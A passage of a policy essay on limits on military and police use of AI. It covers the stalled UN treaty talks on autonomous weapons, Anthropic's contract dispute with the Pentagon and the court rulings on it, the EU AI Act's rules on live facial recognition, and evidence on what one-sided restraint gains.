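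The next step was to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. In October a Peruvian ambassador proposed finishing a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A week later 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

The conference that had to decide met from 16 to 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes its last night. At about two in the morning, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, the states had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the prohibitions. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the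 same outcome. The expert group has two more years to draft a text, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

JURIST reports that Russia argued that existing law already covers such weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one. American and Russian officials can each fairly say that the other country resists limits. In the stag hunt, each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do so, but these two countries have given each other little reason for trust.

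Voluntary declarations have lost support too. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a list of 20 principles, according to Dawn. By late February the number had reached 40, compared with more than 60 for the previous summit's document (RSIS, 2026). Neither the United States nor China endorsed the principles. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reported that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitate, so the numbers don't only measure opinions about AI.

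At the summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but didn't want to limit themselves compared with adversaries. He thought the speed of Russia and China made it more urgent both to develop AI and to work on using it responsibly. Officials who make the adversary claim usually conclude only that developing AI is more urgent.

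The United States has also changed its position. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but later joined Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi in voting against a similar one. The American delegation objected that the later resolution could lead to global governance of AI. China did not vote against it.

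In Lima in November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed on one narrow limit, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty, provides for no inspections and leaves "control" undefined. They could agree partly because neither country gains from a machine that might start a nuclear war by mistake. For the same reason, each could keep to the limit even if it suspected the other of cheating.

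On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The United States, China and Russia are all G20 members, so Burnham will need support from the governments that have just resisted binding rules in Geneva. Incident disclosure may be the most useful part for judging claims about adversaries' AI, because it would produce evidence of how well other countries' systems work.

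### Anthropic's two limits

Sometimes the limit is in a supplier's contract. Hegseth's January 2026 memo called for contracts that allow "any lawful use". Anthropic rejected those terms, refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March, the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

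Anthropic did not dispute that the country has dangerous adversaries. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement on 26 February that AI should help democracies defeat autocratic opponents. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but argued that current models were not reliable enough to run them. That limit was mainly about testing, and better models could remove the reason for it. The limit on surveillance was about citizens' rights, a problem that better models would make worse.

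The Pentagon mainly argued that the military, not a company, should decide which lawful uses to make of a tool it has bought. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, also told CBS News that the military had to be prepared for what China was doing. The point about China has some force for weapons, but it does nothing to justify mass surveillance of Americans.

The government has a reasonable point about authority. Voters can't remove a company's chief executive, and an army can't depend on software its supplier might restrict during a war. But a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, and the designation went further.

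"Lawful" also permits more than it may seem to. American agencies can buy large amounts of data about citizens' movements and browsing without a warrant, so a company's limit can forbid surveillance that the law allows. In his June memorandum, Trump rules out only unlawful domestic surveillance and directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their AI. In the analysis for CFR, Nguyen writes that nobody has settled who may set the limits, and argues that Congress should. That would answer the Pentagon's objection to letting a company decide.

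Each side has won once in court. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

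These rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier. They aren't evidence that Anthropic's limits would help China, or that removing those limits would help the United States.

### Live facial recognition in the European Union

The EU's AI Act is a good test of the rule that criminals' conduct doesn't release the police from their obligations to everyone else. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for particular missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, and to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life. They may also use it to find a suspect in one of 16 types of serious crime, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

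Even then, the country must have passed a law that allows it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an urgent case, the police may start first but must ask for approval within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data.

The list of crimes includes murder, rape, terrorism and armed robbery, but not fraud, so police can't use the cameras to look for someone merely because that person committed fraud with a cloned voice. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, used a longer list of 32 offences that included fraud. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban live facial recognition completely, but national governments insisted on exceptions. The final law is stricter than the draft but looser than Parliament wanted.

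Governments won those exceptions mainly by citing terrorism and violent crime. That is a better argument than criminals' use of AI, because a camera can help find a kidnapper. Since then, police have more directly used the claim that adversaries already have AI to ask for faster approval of AI tools in general. Harici reports that authorities want to "fight fire with fire", though Ebner's proposed fast track for emergencies would not change the limits on live facial recognition.

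The Act already lets police begin a search before they get approval in urgent cases. Legislators should therefore ask which other tools a fast track would cover and how many cases the current delay has harmed. If they create a fast track, they could copy the 24-hour deadline and the duty to delete the data. They should also be wary of any later proposal to add AI-enabled fraud to the list of crimes, since live cameras would rarely help against it.

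### What restraint can gain and lose

Defenders of one-sided limits often argue that such limits win a country trust and allies. In 2019, researchers tested part of this claim with 6,258 people in the United States, Britain and France. Participants read randomly assigned descriptions of an imaginary civil war in which the government and the rebels each either followed or violated the laws of war.

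On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval was about 0.55 to 0.60 for a side that followed the law and 0.35 to 0.40 for one that violated it. The researchers found no evidence that this drop in approval depended on what the other side did, so an enemy's crimes didn't seem to excuse a side that broke the law.

Following the law also won some practical support. In Britain, for instance, the share who would send troops to help the government rose from 12 to 16 per cent. The researchers repeated the test with 549 Americans in 2024, telling some that important American interests were at stake and others that little was. Following the law raised approval of the foreign government from 0.35 to 0.55 in the first group, a larger increase than in the second.

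The experiment only partly supports the argument about allies. It was about foreign armies, and several other studies have found that people care less about the laws of war when their own soldiers are fighting. None of the participants read about AI. They all read that each side either followed or broke the law, so we can't tell from the results whether following the law raised approval or breaking it lowered approval. Participants also took the reports as true, whereas in a real war each side accuses the other of lying.

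Limits can also reduce errors, though only if people apply them. NOTUS reports that early in the war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. American policy already called for human judgment, but a more specific rule might have prevented the mistake, such as one requiring an officer to look at a recent image of a building before approving a strike.

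The strongest objection is that an enemy can exploit limits it doesn't share, for example by putting a command post in a hospital. The laws of war already deal with part of this problem. A hospital that the enemy uses to do harm can lose its protection after a warning, although the attacker must still avoid excessive harm to the patients. An official who says the law leaves soldiers helpless should explain why such provisions are inadequate. NIPP's argument that China would evade its obligations while the United States kept to them is more convincing when applied to an agreement on numbers of weapons than to a rule that protects patients.

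Suppose an army requires a person to approve every drone strike, and its enemy learns of the rule. The enemy can then prevent strikes by jamming the radio link, because a drone that can't reach its operator won't attack. If jamming stops 30 of every 100 drones, dropping the rule would let those 30 choose their own targets. If they were wrong a tenth of the time, they would hit 27 correct targets and three wrong ones.

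An official who wants to drop the rule should give figures like these and say what the three wrong targets might be. They might be wrecked vehicles on an empty stretch of front, or ambulances near a town. The army could then drop the rule on the empty stretch and keep it near the town. It could also keep the rule everywhere and control some of the drones through fibre-optic cables, which the enemy can't jam.
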